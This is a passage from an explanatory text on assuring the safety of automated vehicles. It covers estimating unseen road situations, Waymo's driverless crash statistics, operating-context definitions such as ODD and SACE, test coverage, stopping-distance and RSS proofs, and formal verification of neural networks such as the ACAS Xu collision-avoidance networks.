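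A vehicle can also have a low overall failure rate and still fail every time in a particular situation. Suppose a child steps out in moderate fog once in every 100 million miles, and the vehicle hits the child every time. This adds 10⁻⁸ to the failure rate per mile, which is a tenth of the clear-weather rate and far too little to detect with most test fleets. But the vehicle violates the requirement if E includes that fog.

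### Situations that have not yet occurred

Engineers know to record rain, but other situations have never come up in testing. Testers can't list these situations, but they can estimate their combined probability using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

A fleet might log 200 objects lying in the road: 120 plastic bags, 50 cardboard boxes, 20 pieces of tyre, 6 ladders, one mattress, one sofa, one canoe and one wheelie bin. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next object will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. Here that gives 4/200, or 2%.

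This works because an object removed at random from the 200 can stand in for the next one the fleet will meet. The other 199 include another of the same type unless the removed object is the mattress, the sofa, the canoe or the wheelie bin, so the chance of finding no match is 4 in 200, or 2%.

The Good–Turing estimate can also help show whether repairing problems one at a time will make much difference. Suppose two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise about once every 100,000 miles. In the first fleet, a single type of event causes all the surprises. In the second, a thousand types contribute equally, so each occurs about once every 100 million miles. After a million miles, each fleet has met around ten surprises. The first has met the same one ten times, and one successful repair removes the danger. The second has probably met ten different ones, and successfully repairing all ten leaves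 99% of the danger. Both fleets have the same failure rate, but the estimate is 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

The 2% estimate is rough because it rests on only four objects seen once, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. The estimate also assumes that future objects come from the same roads as past ones, and it doesn't predict what a new object will be or how the vehicle will respond to it. Like foreseeability, it depends on the level of detail. If the log also recorded the colour, size and position of each box, almost every entry would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. If the log recorded every entry only as "object", the estimate would be zero.

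### What 270 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. On 24 September 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reported that its vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Across five metropolitan areas, it reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

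These are strong results, and Waymo's method is fairly careful. It counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that US regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then adjusts the human figures to match where its own vehicles drive, because crash rates vary widely between districts of the same city.

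The adjustment applies the operational-profile sum to human drivers, weighting their crash rate in each area by the fleet's share of driving there. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight in the centre, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their city-wide rate is 3.5. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 6.5. If the fleet had four injury crashes per million miles, its rate would be higher than the unadjusted human rate but about 38% lower than the adjusted one.

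Waymo gives city-by-city figures for injury crashes up to March 2026:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |
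| All five | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

The human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. Waymo's record in Los Angeles would show an 87% reduction against the San Francisco benchmark, instead of 62%. Much of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the streets and the people driving on them.

The comparison has several limitations. Police never hear about many injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 73%. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for measuring the effect on road safety today but less useful for comparing the vehicles with a sober, attentive person. The totals also combine every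 version of the software that has driven without a human, so they are only indirect evidence about the current version.

Waymo does most of this work itself, but it publishes the mileage and crash files so that others can repeat the calculations. In 2025 Waymo reported a 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over its first 56.7 million miles, in a paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal. The latest figure, 93%, includes those miles, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. Outside criticism has focused on how widely the data apply. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the rarity of catastrophic crashes and to the vehicles' restriction to urban roads that the company has already mapped.

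Waymo's 270 million miles are very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they do not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The formula assumes that nobody dies and that the software stays the same, and it uses a national average death rate that includes freeways. Waymo doesn't compare fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result. It also collected these miles in a working taxi service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. Waymo uses other means, including a safety case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough, and later checks that judgement against the crash record.

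None of this shows whether the vehicles meet the pedestrian requirement. Up to March 2026 they were in six crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 81 predicted by the benchmark. That is a very good rate, but without a definite E nobody can say how many of the six crashes violated the requirement. The average also reveals little about rare conditions, such as a power cut that darkens a city's traffic signals, because they would account for very few of the 270 million miles.

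The figures apply to surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, where it often snows in winter. Its published crash record contains almost no evidence about whether its vehicles would stop for a pedestrian on a snow-covered street there.

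## How an operating context is written down

The developer of a driverless taxi has to state whether its operating context includes snow-covered streets in Denver, because crash records can't be used to determine whether the taxi has to stop for pedestrians there. A useful statement describes where the system will work, what it will do there and what can happen around it, precisely enough for a tester to decide whether a given street on a given night is within the limits.

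### Stage 1 of the York method

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* sets out a method with eight stages, the first of which deals entirely with the operating context. In the current version, Stage 1 has four activities. Developers define what the system will do autonomously, the conditions in which it will do it and the scenarios that can arise there, then argue that these definitions are good enough to support a safety case. They start from a written concept of the system, such as a set of use cases, and return to earlier activities when a later one reveals something new.

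A system often performs only some of its functions autonomously. A robot that delivers small packages around an office might rely on a person to load and unload them, so its developers record that it does not do this itself. If somebody has to watch the system and intervene, the developers also record where that person's responsibility begins and ends.

The operational domain model (ODM), which comes next, sets out the developers' assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will operate, and the limits within which they can show that it is acceptably safe. It has to include anything the system may encounter, even if it is unrelated to the system's task, such as a cleaner's bucket that the delivery robot could run into.

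Developers also write operating scenarios, because a list of conditions does not describe how events unfold. A corridor containing a robot and office staff is a scene, or snapshot. It becomes a scenario when the robot and a staff member approach the same right-angled corner from opposite directions.

Developers then validate the ODM by checking that its scope and level of detail are appropriate. For the scenarios, the guidance recommends review by a range of experienced people, with simulations to help them understand the events correctly. Developers can also find gaps by checking data from systems already in use for encounters that match none of the scenarios.

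In the last activity, developers combine this material into an argument whose top claim is that the stated context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. They support this claim by arguing that the ODM includes every element of the environment that could affect safety, that it describes each one in appropriate detail, and that they have identified the relevant scenarios. The validation reports are the main evidence.

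Uber would have struggled to make this argument for its test vehicle in Tempe. It would have had to claim that it had identified every relevant way of crossing a street, but its own operators' experience with jaywalkers contradicted that. Reviewers can notice such a contradiction only if they see the operators' records.

### What goes into an ODD

In the car industry, the operational design domain (ODD) serves the same purpose as the ODM. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the 2021 edition, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". The definition gives examples, such as limits on geography, environment and time of day, and the presence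 or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road, but it introduces them with "including, but not limited to", so it doesn't specify everything an ODD should contain.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a more detailed vocabulary, which sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups. The last column of this table shows how the organisers of an off-road trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park filled in similar headings.

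| Family | Attributes in ISO 34503 | Limits in the Olympic Park trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable areas, junctions, permanent and temporary structures | Shared space only; no ice, flooding, potholes or ruts |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, light, connectivity | Wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow, day or night |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised traffic |

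The trial's limits come from *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification that informed the ISO standard. BSI, the British standards body, has since replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025*, a guide to using ISO 34503.

These limits are much more precise than "good weather", but they are still ambiguous. The British specification requires a rainfall limit to include its averaging period, which the trial's limit omits. An hourly average of 10 mm/h could mean an hour of steady rain or a five-minute cloudburst at 120 mm/h followed by 55 dry minutes. The cloudburst would far exceed a 10 mm/h limit based on one-minute averages.

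The trial's context also exists in two slightly different versions. A checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", while a text version allows both with no stated depth limit. An operator following the text might therefore send the vehicle through a deep puddle, a condition that a tester following the checklist might never have tried.

Even a carefully worded ODD description can change meaning when someone revises the definitions of its terms. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) therefore recommends tying each description to a single version of the language it uses. For example, if an ODD allows "all urban roads" and a later version of the language adds a new type of street to that category, the ODD would include streets on which nobody had tested the vehicle.

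ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where a vehicle will work. In Denver, for example, the target operational domain includes snow even if the vehicle's ODD does not. According to the standard, no practical ODD covers everything that can occur where the vehicle is deployed, so developers need an objective boundary for the ODD and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

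The standard applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves only under stated conditions. At level 5, the top of SAE's scale, a vehicle's ODD is "unlimited", meaning the vehicle can operate everywhere. Because that ODD excludes nothing, a safety claim for such a vehicle is hard to verify in the same way as a requirement covering "all foreseeable situations".

### Disagreement over what an ODD is

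*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews about operating contexts for automated driving with 13 people, most of whom worked for suppliers or carmakers. All accepted the J3016 definition of an operational design domain (ODD), but most called it incomplete. A common complaint was that it left out the state of the vehicle, such as what its sensors can do, and ten interviewees wanted it to mention road and lane conditions explicitly. Two thought "context" and "ODD" meant the same thing, while most saw the ODD as a representation of a wider context.

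The interviewees also differed on where to begin. One described starting with a use case, exploring its context and deriving the ODD from that. Another started with an ODD, kept the use cases that fitted it, and widened the ODD as the team learned what the system could do. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach for farm machinery, beginning with a use case such as threshing or seeding.

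The interviewees also complained that different teams cannot easily compare contexts that use phrases such as "good weather conditions", and that nobody had an agreed method for deciding whether an ODD was complete. This uncertainty can lead developers to choose a very restrictive ODD and expand it slowly. The study is small, and more than half of the interviewees worked for two suppliers. It also predates ISO 34503, which provides the common format they wanted but does not remove the problem of completeness.

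Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, argue that developers have to validate not only the ODD but also the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it performs and how it manages faults. Developers should either make sure the vehicle handles each combination of these four or declare that combination out of scope.

Their list of factors for the ODD alone goes well beyond the weather and a boundary on a map to include the slope of the road, local driving customs and how recent the map data is. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), a post on Koopman's website, gives the example of Canton Avenue, an extremely steep, partly cobbled street in Pittsburgh where cars slide in winter. It is less than four miles from the city centre, so anyone who defined the ODD as a circle around the centre could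 easily include it by accident.

Where a written operating context covers jaywalkers depends on how developers divide it up. Koopman and Fratrik list people who cross midblock under events rather than in the ODD. ISO 34503 includes road users in the ODD but describes their behaviour in scenarios. Under either scheme, a developer could publish a detailed ODD without mentioning that people cross away from crosswalks. The pedestrian requirement therefore needs stated scenarios as well as an ODD.

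Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of an ODD, including "everything that an automotive system can be exposed to on the road" and the much narrower set of conditions in which a vehicle can operate safely. They object to ODDs that restrict the vehicle's own behaviour, because they think safety requirements should do that. If "the vehicle drives slowly in rain" is part of the ODD, a vehicle that speeds in the rain has left its operating context instead of violating a safety requirement.

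Osborne and Hawkins proposed the ODM partly to avoid this confusion. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, also blames ambiguous definitions for many misunderstandings, but prefers to keep the term ODD and define it formally. Despite these disagreements, a developer can still state a testable context, as long as everyone working on the vehicle uses the same definition.

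### How much detail to include

A context described in too little detail can hide differences that affect safety, while one described in too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. SACE gives the example of an office robot whose ODM lists "doors". Lidar may fail to detect a translucent door, so the ODM should also specify what the doors are made of. The ODM for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately. The braking experiments by Bennaceur and colleagues show why this distinction matters.

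Leaving out detail also commits the developer to handling more conditions. Under the British specification, a developer who allows a general attribute has to handle everything the specification lists beneath it, even if the ODD doesn't mention it. An ODD that allows "rainfall" without setting a limit therefore includes cloudbursts of more than 100 mm/h.

Osborne and Hawkins compare two ways of choosing what detail to include. One is to list every conceivable object in advance and describe each by features such as size, texture and colour. People, for example, would be described by height, age, body type, clothing and headgear. Much of this information would have no effect on safety. A long list also tends to produce requirements to detect and classify everything on it, so engineers may give the robot abilities it does not need.

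Osborne and Hawkins prefer to begin with a rough description, such as "moving objects" and "fixed objects", and add detail only when safety analysis shows that it matters. They illustrate this with moisture. Rain might matter because it makes the floor slippery or obscures a camera lens, and spilled coffee can also make a floor slippery. Until engineers have chosen the tyres and the camera, they cannot tell which kind of moisture to describe.

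They tried this approach on a real office robot. Their first model listed little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. Safety analysis then suggested that some objects might be hard for the available sensors to detect. After choosing the sensors, the team added a cardboard box, a transparent container, an office chair with five castors and details of the lighting to the model. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three objects under every lighting condition. Few people would have thought to list the base of an office chair in advance, and with other sensors it might not have mattered.

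Adding detail gradually takes less work, and it fits Poddey and colleagues' observation that the relevant parts of a context depend on how the system works. Its weakness is that analysts add a distinction only after they suspect that it matters. Long lists such as ISO's attributes or Koopman and Fratrik's factors can help if analysts use them to prompt questions rather than copying every item into the model. The evidence for adding detail gradually is also thin, because Osborne and Hawkins had applied it to only one system.

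Ryan and McDermid argue that testing a learned detector only against the categories in an ODD can give false confidence, because people choose those categories while the detector responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. In one of their examples, a detector identified street art on a building as a bus. A person describing a city would have little reason to treat a mural as a possible vehicle. They propose examining the trained component to find out where it is unreliable, but are not yet sure how feasible this is.

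### The pedestrian requirement with a context

The pedestrian requirement can now drop "in all foreseeable situations" and name its conditions:

> The vehicle shall begin braking within 0.5 seconds of a pedestrian becoming visible in its path, and shall stop before reaching the pedestrian, whenever:
>
> - the vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h or less;
> - the road and brakes allow a deceleration of at least 4 m/s²; and
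> - the pedestrian is at least 15 metres away when first visible in the vehicle's path.

Each number gives a tester something to set or measure.

| Clause | What a tester can do |
|---|---|
| Speed of at most 30 km/h | Choose the test speeds and discard runs above the limit |
| Braking of at least 4 m/s² | Measure the deceleration available on the test surface and choose one that only just qualifies |
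| Pedestrian visible from 15 m | Mark the point at which a dummy must come into view |
| Reaction within 0.5 s | Time the delay between the dummy coming into view and the start of braking |

The bulleted conditions describe the context, while the reaction time is a requirement on the vehicle. Measuring the reaction time helps the tester locate the cause of a failure. If the vehicle takes 0.9 seconds to start braking, the tester should examine the detector and the software. If it starts in time but still hits the dummy, the tester should check the speed and the available braking. A short calculation can show whether the vehicle can stop within 15 metres given these four numbers.

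The limits also determine the hardest test for the brakes. A vehicle needs more distance to stop when it is going faster or has less grip, so the hardest run in the context is at 30 km/h, with 4 m/s² of braking and 15 metres in which to stop. The detector has no single hardest case, because it might recognise an adult at 15 metres and miss a child at 25.

If "visible" means "visible to the vehicle's detector", every pedestrian the detector misses falls outside the context, so a miss never counts as a failure. The developer should define visibility independently of the detector, for example by requiring a clear line of sight from the camera to the pedestrian, with light and fog measured by a separate instrument. Testers could then determine whether the context includes the child in moderate fog, and two assessors should reach the same answer.

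Including speed in the operating context raises the question that troubled Osborne and Hawkins, because the vehicle controls its own speed. The requirement would no longer apply if the vehicle accelerated to 35 km/h, so the developer needs a separate requirement that the vehicle stay at or below 30 km/h wherever pedestrians may step out.

The rewritten requirement does not cover a child who runs out from behind a van eight metres ahead. The developer has to handle that case some other way, perhaps by making the vehicle slow down beside parked vans.

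### Counting what the tests cover

A written context makes it possible to measure coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions or scenarios that the evidence addresses. ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD for this purpose, and UN Regulation 185 also has coverage requirements.

Suppose a developer describes the situations in its context by four attributes with three values each. This gives 3⁴, or 81, combinations. Pairwise testing means choosing tests so that every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Here nine tests are enough:

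| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Adult | From the left |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Child | From the right |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Wheelchair user | Along the lane |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Child | Along the lane |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Wheelchair user | From the left |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Adult | From the right |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Wheelchair user | From the right |
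| 8 | Night | Rain | Adult | Along the lane |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Child | From the left |

The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. The earlier example of fifteen attributes with five values each has billions of combinations, but 50 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values.

A coverage percentage means little unless the developer explains what was counted. The nine tests in the table cover 100% of the individual values and 100% of the pairs, but only a third of the 108 possible sets of three values and 11% of the 81 full combinations. A developer can also raise the percentage by describing the context in less detail. Without the weather column, there are only 27 full combinations, and the same nine tests cover a third of them.

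Pairwise tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once. A vehicle that always fails to detect children in fog would fail test 9, but one that fails to detect them in fog only at dusk would pass all nine tests. The table covers each pair of these conditions but never combines all three. Osborne and Hawkins describe a possible hazard of this kind, in which an autonomous system becomes effectively blind if the light level is 11 lux or less and both the artificial lighting and the infrared camera fail. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination of factors can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each factor separately.

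Coverage also measures only whether tests were run, so a developer could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage even if the vehicle failed every test in the table. If the developer did not think to include crosswalks as an attribute, no coverage figure based on this table can reveal that the vehicle ignores people who cross outside them.

### Scenarios that nobody has identified

According to SACE, a complex, open environment such as an urban street has too many operating scenarios for anyone to specify them all in detail. Some scenarios will therefore remain unidentified even when the ODM has a clear boundary. Developers will not assess these scenarios or put specific protection in place for them.

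This is in tension with SACE's argument pattern, in which developers claim to have identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly". Elsewhere, the guidance asks for evidence that the scenarios are "sufficiently complete and correct", which is a more realistic claim for a city street. But Stage 1 sets no threshold for sufficiency, so developers and assessors have to judge it case by case. The Good–Turing method can help them by estimating how often a vehicle will still encounter something new within its operating context, if someone keeps a suitable log.

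Because some surprises will remain, the guidance treats resilience as an important requirement even while the system stays within its ODM. A resilient system can adapt safely to events that nobody planned for. Stage 7 covers operation outside the ODM.

Stating the context also determines who is responsible when something unexpected happens. The project team may not have imagined a man carrying a large mirror across the road, but if he comes into view 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 25 km/h on a dry street, he is within the stated context and the vehicle has to stop for him. Under the original wording, which covered "all foreseeable situations", the manufacturer could have argued that he was unforeseeable.

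## Proving a requirement under stated assumptions

Even a clearly stated context usually contains too many situations to test one by one. The nine pairwise tests for pedestrians, for example, left 72 of the 81 combinations untried. A proof can cover every situation in the context at once, because it shows what must follow from the conditions that define the context.

Such proofs often take an assume-guarantee form, showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions A, the system guarantees G. In the earlier formula, A belongs to W, the facts about the world, and G corresponds to the requirement R. For the rewritten pedestrian requirement, A is the set of limits on speed, braking and visibility, and G is that the vehicle starts braking within half a second and stops before reaching the pedestrian. If conditions fall outside any of these limits, the vehicle may still stop in time, but the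 proof no longer shows that it will.

Engineers can also divide a proof between components. The detector team might guarantee that the detector reports any pedestrian in clear view within 0.3 seconds. The braking team can then assume that the report arrives and guarantee that the system applies the brakes within another 0.2 seconds. Together, these guarantees give a reaction time of at most 0.5 seconds.

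Verifying components separately can fail when they depend on each other. Suppose the detector works only at speeds up to 30 km/h, and the speed controller slows the vehicle to 30 km/h only after the detector reports people nearby. A vehicle that arrives at 50 km/h may never slow down, even though both components meet their specifications. To rule this out, engineers have to show that the assumptions hold at the start and that the components keep them true from each moment to the next.

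### Whether the vehicle can stop in time

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is:

d = vρ + v²/(2b)

Here v is the vehicle's speed when the pedestrian becomes visible, ρ is the reaction time and b is the deceleration. The vehicle travels a distance of vρ before the brakes act. Braking then takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b) to the distance.

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the formula gives these results for a pedestrian 15 metres away:

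| Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m/s² | 12.8 m | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 31.1 m | 41 km/h |
| 30 km/h on ice | 1.5 m/s² | 27.3 m | 22 km/h |

The first row is the worst case for braking that the requirement allows, so a vehicle within the stated limits never needs more than 12.8 metres to stop.

The same formula gives the highest possible speed limit. Setting d to 15 metres gives v² + 4v − 120 = 0, and the positive solution is 9.14 m/s, or about 32.9 km/h. Above that speed, the vehicle cannot meet the requirement unless it reacts faster or brakes harder. The requirement therefore helps set the limits of the operating context.

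The highest safe speed changes when the other numbers change. On ice, with a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², it is 21.6 km/h. The child who runs out from behind a van eight metres ahead falls outside the stated context, but a vehicle with normal grip could stop in time from 22.5 km/h. A developer can therefore replace the fixed limit with a rule that sets the vehicle's speed according to the grip and the visible distance ahead.

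The proof also depends on an unstated assumption that the pedestrian stays 15 metres from where the vehicle was when it first detected them. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h takes about 2.6 seconds to stop, during which someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 3.6 metres. The vehicle would hit them at about 8 km/h, even though every stated condition held. The developer can either assume that pedestrians do not walk towards the vehicle, which is false on some streets, or lower the speed limit to 28 km/h.

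### Keeping a safe distance from another car

The calculation is harder when the vehicle is following another car, because the result depends on what the other driver does. In 2017, three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

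Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a vehicle never causes a crash, as long as other road users keep within certain limits. It doesn't try to guarantee that the vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other drivers from hitting it and could avoid that risk only by not driving.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS requires the rear car to keep at least this distance:

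d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The symbols are:

- **v_r** and **v_f**: the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- **ρ**: the rear car's reaction time.
- **a**: the most the rear car may accelerate during its reaction time.
- **b_r**: the least deceleration the rear car applies after reacting.
- **b_f**: the greatest deceleration the front car can apply, by assumption.

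The first three terms add up to the longest distance the rear car could travel before stopping, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The required distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or 43.2 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, the distance rises to 62.4 metres.

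Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than this. The rear car must then make the proper response, which is to accelerate at no more than a during its reaction time and brake at b_r or more afterwards. The proof is by induction. The rear car starts from a safe gap, and if the gap later becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off again until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to every later dangerous situation on the trip.

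With several cars nearby, the vehicle calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and applies the strictest. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that don't conflict. If they had also required a vehicle to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

RSS also avoids a weakness of test mileage, which is hard to carry over to new software. The distance rule doesn't depend on how the developer builds the system, so the proof still applies after an update if the new version follows the rule. The developer still has to show that it does. The formula also relies on accurate positions and speeds for the cars. If the sensors overestimate the gap by ten metres, a vehicle could follow the rule according to its own measurements and still hit the car in front.

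*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that the original RSS rules were not written in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translated RSS into a form that the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check, and proved that cars do not collide along the direction of the lane. The researchers also generated Python code from the model and used monitors to compare simulated cars with it. A counterexample found in simulation could show where the model needed correcting.

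### Choosing assumptions about other people

The value a developer chooses for the front car's braking has a large effect. The next table shows how many five-metre cars could pass a point on one lane if every car kept exactly the required gap, with the other numbers unchanged from the RSS example.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 28.2 m | 2,170 |
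| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| No limit | 68.2 m | 980 |

The last row treats the front car as if it could stop instantly. That assumption is very safe, but under it the lane could carry less than half the traffic it could under the first assumption. A developer who wants short gaps has a reason to assume that the front car brakes gently, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values.

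The engineering standard IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model has to consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of common driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles move. The aim is to make the vehicle safer without restricting its driving unnecessarily.

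Describing how vehicles move, rather than why, avoids some of the difficulty with "foreseeable". A driver might brake suddenly for a duck, a dropped phone or a missed turning, and nobody could list every reason. A developer who assumes that no driver brakes harder than 8 m/s² has covered all of them, as long as that assumption holds.

Someone still has to choose the values. IEEE 3321, a companion document (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values that suit a scenario, update them as the scenario develops and check them against the safety model's output. Two developers could follow this advice and still choose different values. IEEE's working group also states that compliance with the recommended practice "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

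### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can analyse the braking formula easily because they wrote it. A neural network calculates its output from thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot tell what it will do by reading them. They can still prove properties of networks, and a well-known early example comes from aviation.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.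 The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The developers of an earlier version had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote ten properties, each covering a bounded region of inputs. The third has this form:

- **Assume:** the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards this one. This aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.
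- **Guarantee:** the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

The region contains infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed. Katz and colleagues proved that the guarantee held for every combination in all 42 networks they checked, using about eight hours of computing.

They could do this because each unit in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If a unit's input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout a region, its output there follows a straight line, which is easy to analyse. Otherwise, the program may have to split the problem into two cases.

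For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two units, one receiving x and the other −x, and each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 2.5 when x is between −1 and 2. The first unit can output at most 2 and the second at most 1, but adding these maximums gives an upper bound of 3, which is too loose to prove the requirement. Treating negative and nonnegative x separately proves it, because the sum is at most 1 in the first case and at most 2 in the second. If the requirement covered only x between 1 and 2, the second unit would always output zero, and the engineer would not need to split the range.

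An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so splitting on every one could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' program avoided most of these cases by splitting only when necessary. The size of the region still mattered, and the program ran out of time on the seventh property, which covered almost the full range of distances and every angle.

The failures show that the properties themselves also need checking. The second property says that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks but later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A violation of the eighth property, however, was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the team planned to correct by retraining.

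These guarantees are also narrower than a guarantee that aircraft won't collide. In the third property, the aircraft are less than a second apart. In that time, a strong turn of 3° per second would move the aircraft receiving the advice only about 20 feet sideways. The proof rules out an obviously wrong answer, but correct advice might come too late to help. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether following the advice would prevent collisions.

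### What the tools can do now

Verification tools have improved considerably since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. Three settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 problems and found a violation in the other 47.

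The tools can also handle some much larger networks. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 62.5% of the problems on two small vision transformers, which had about 70,000 parameters each but a more complicated internal structure. The team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed the transformer problems and removed the easy ones, so the tool's success rate on an ordinary sample would probably be higher. But the two transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, so proving that their answers are stable would not make them fit for a vehicle.

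Finding violations can be useful too. In 43 of 45 problems involving networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found small pixel changes that altered the network's answer. It proved none of the properties. The networks had correctly classified between 82% and 96% of the German test images.

Verification tools can be wrong. In one set of 50 problems, every property had a hidden violation, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but its developers proposed the set, so the comparison may favor it. On another set of 200 image problems, NNV reported that 190 properties held, while α,β-CROWN reported violations of 29, so the two tools gave conflicting answers on at least 19 problems.

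Part of the difficulty comes from rounding, because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one in a million for checking violations, NNV's count of incorrect results in the main part of the competition rose from 0 to 19. A developer who proves a property of a detector therefore has to make sure the proof applies to the hardware in the vehicle.

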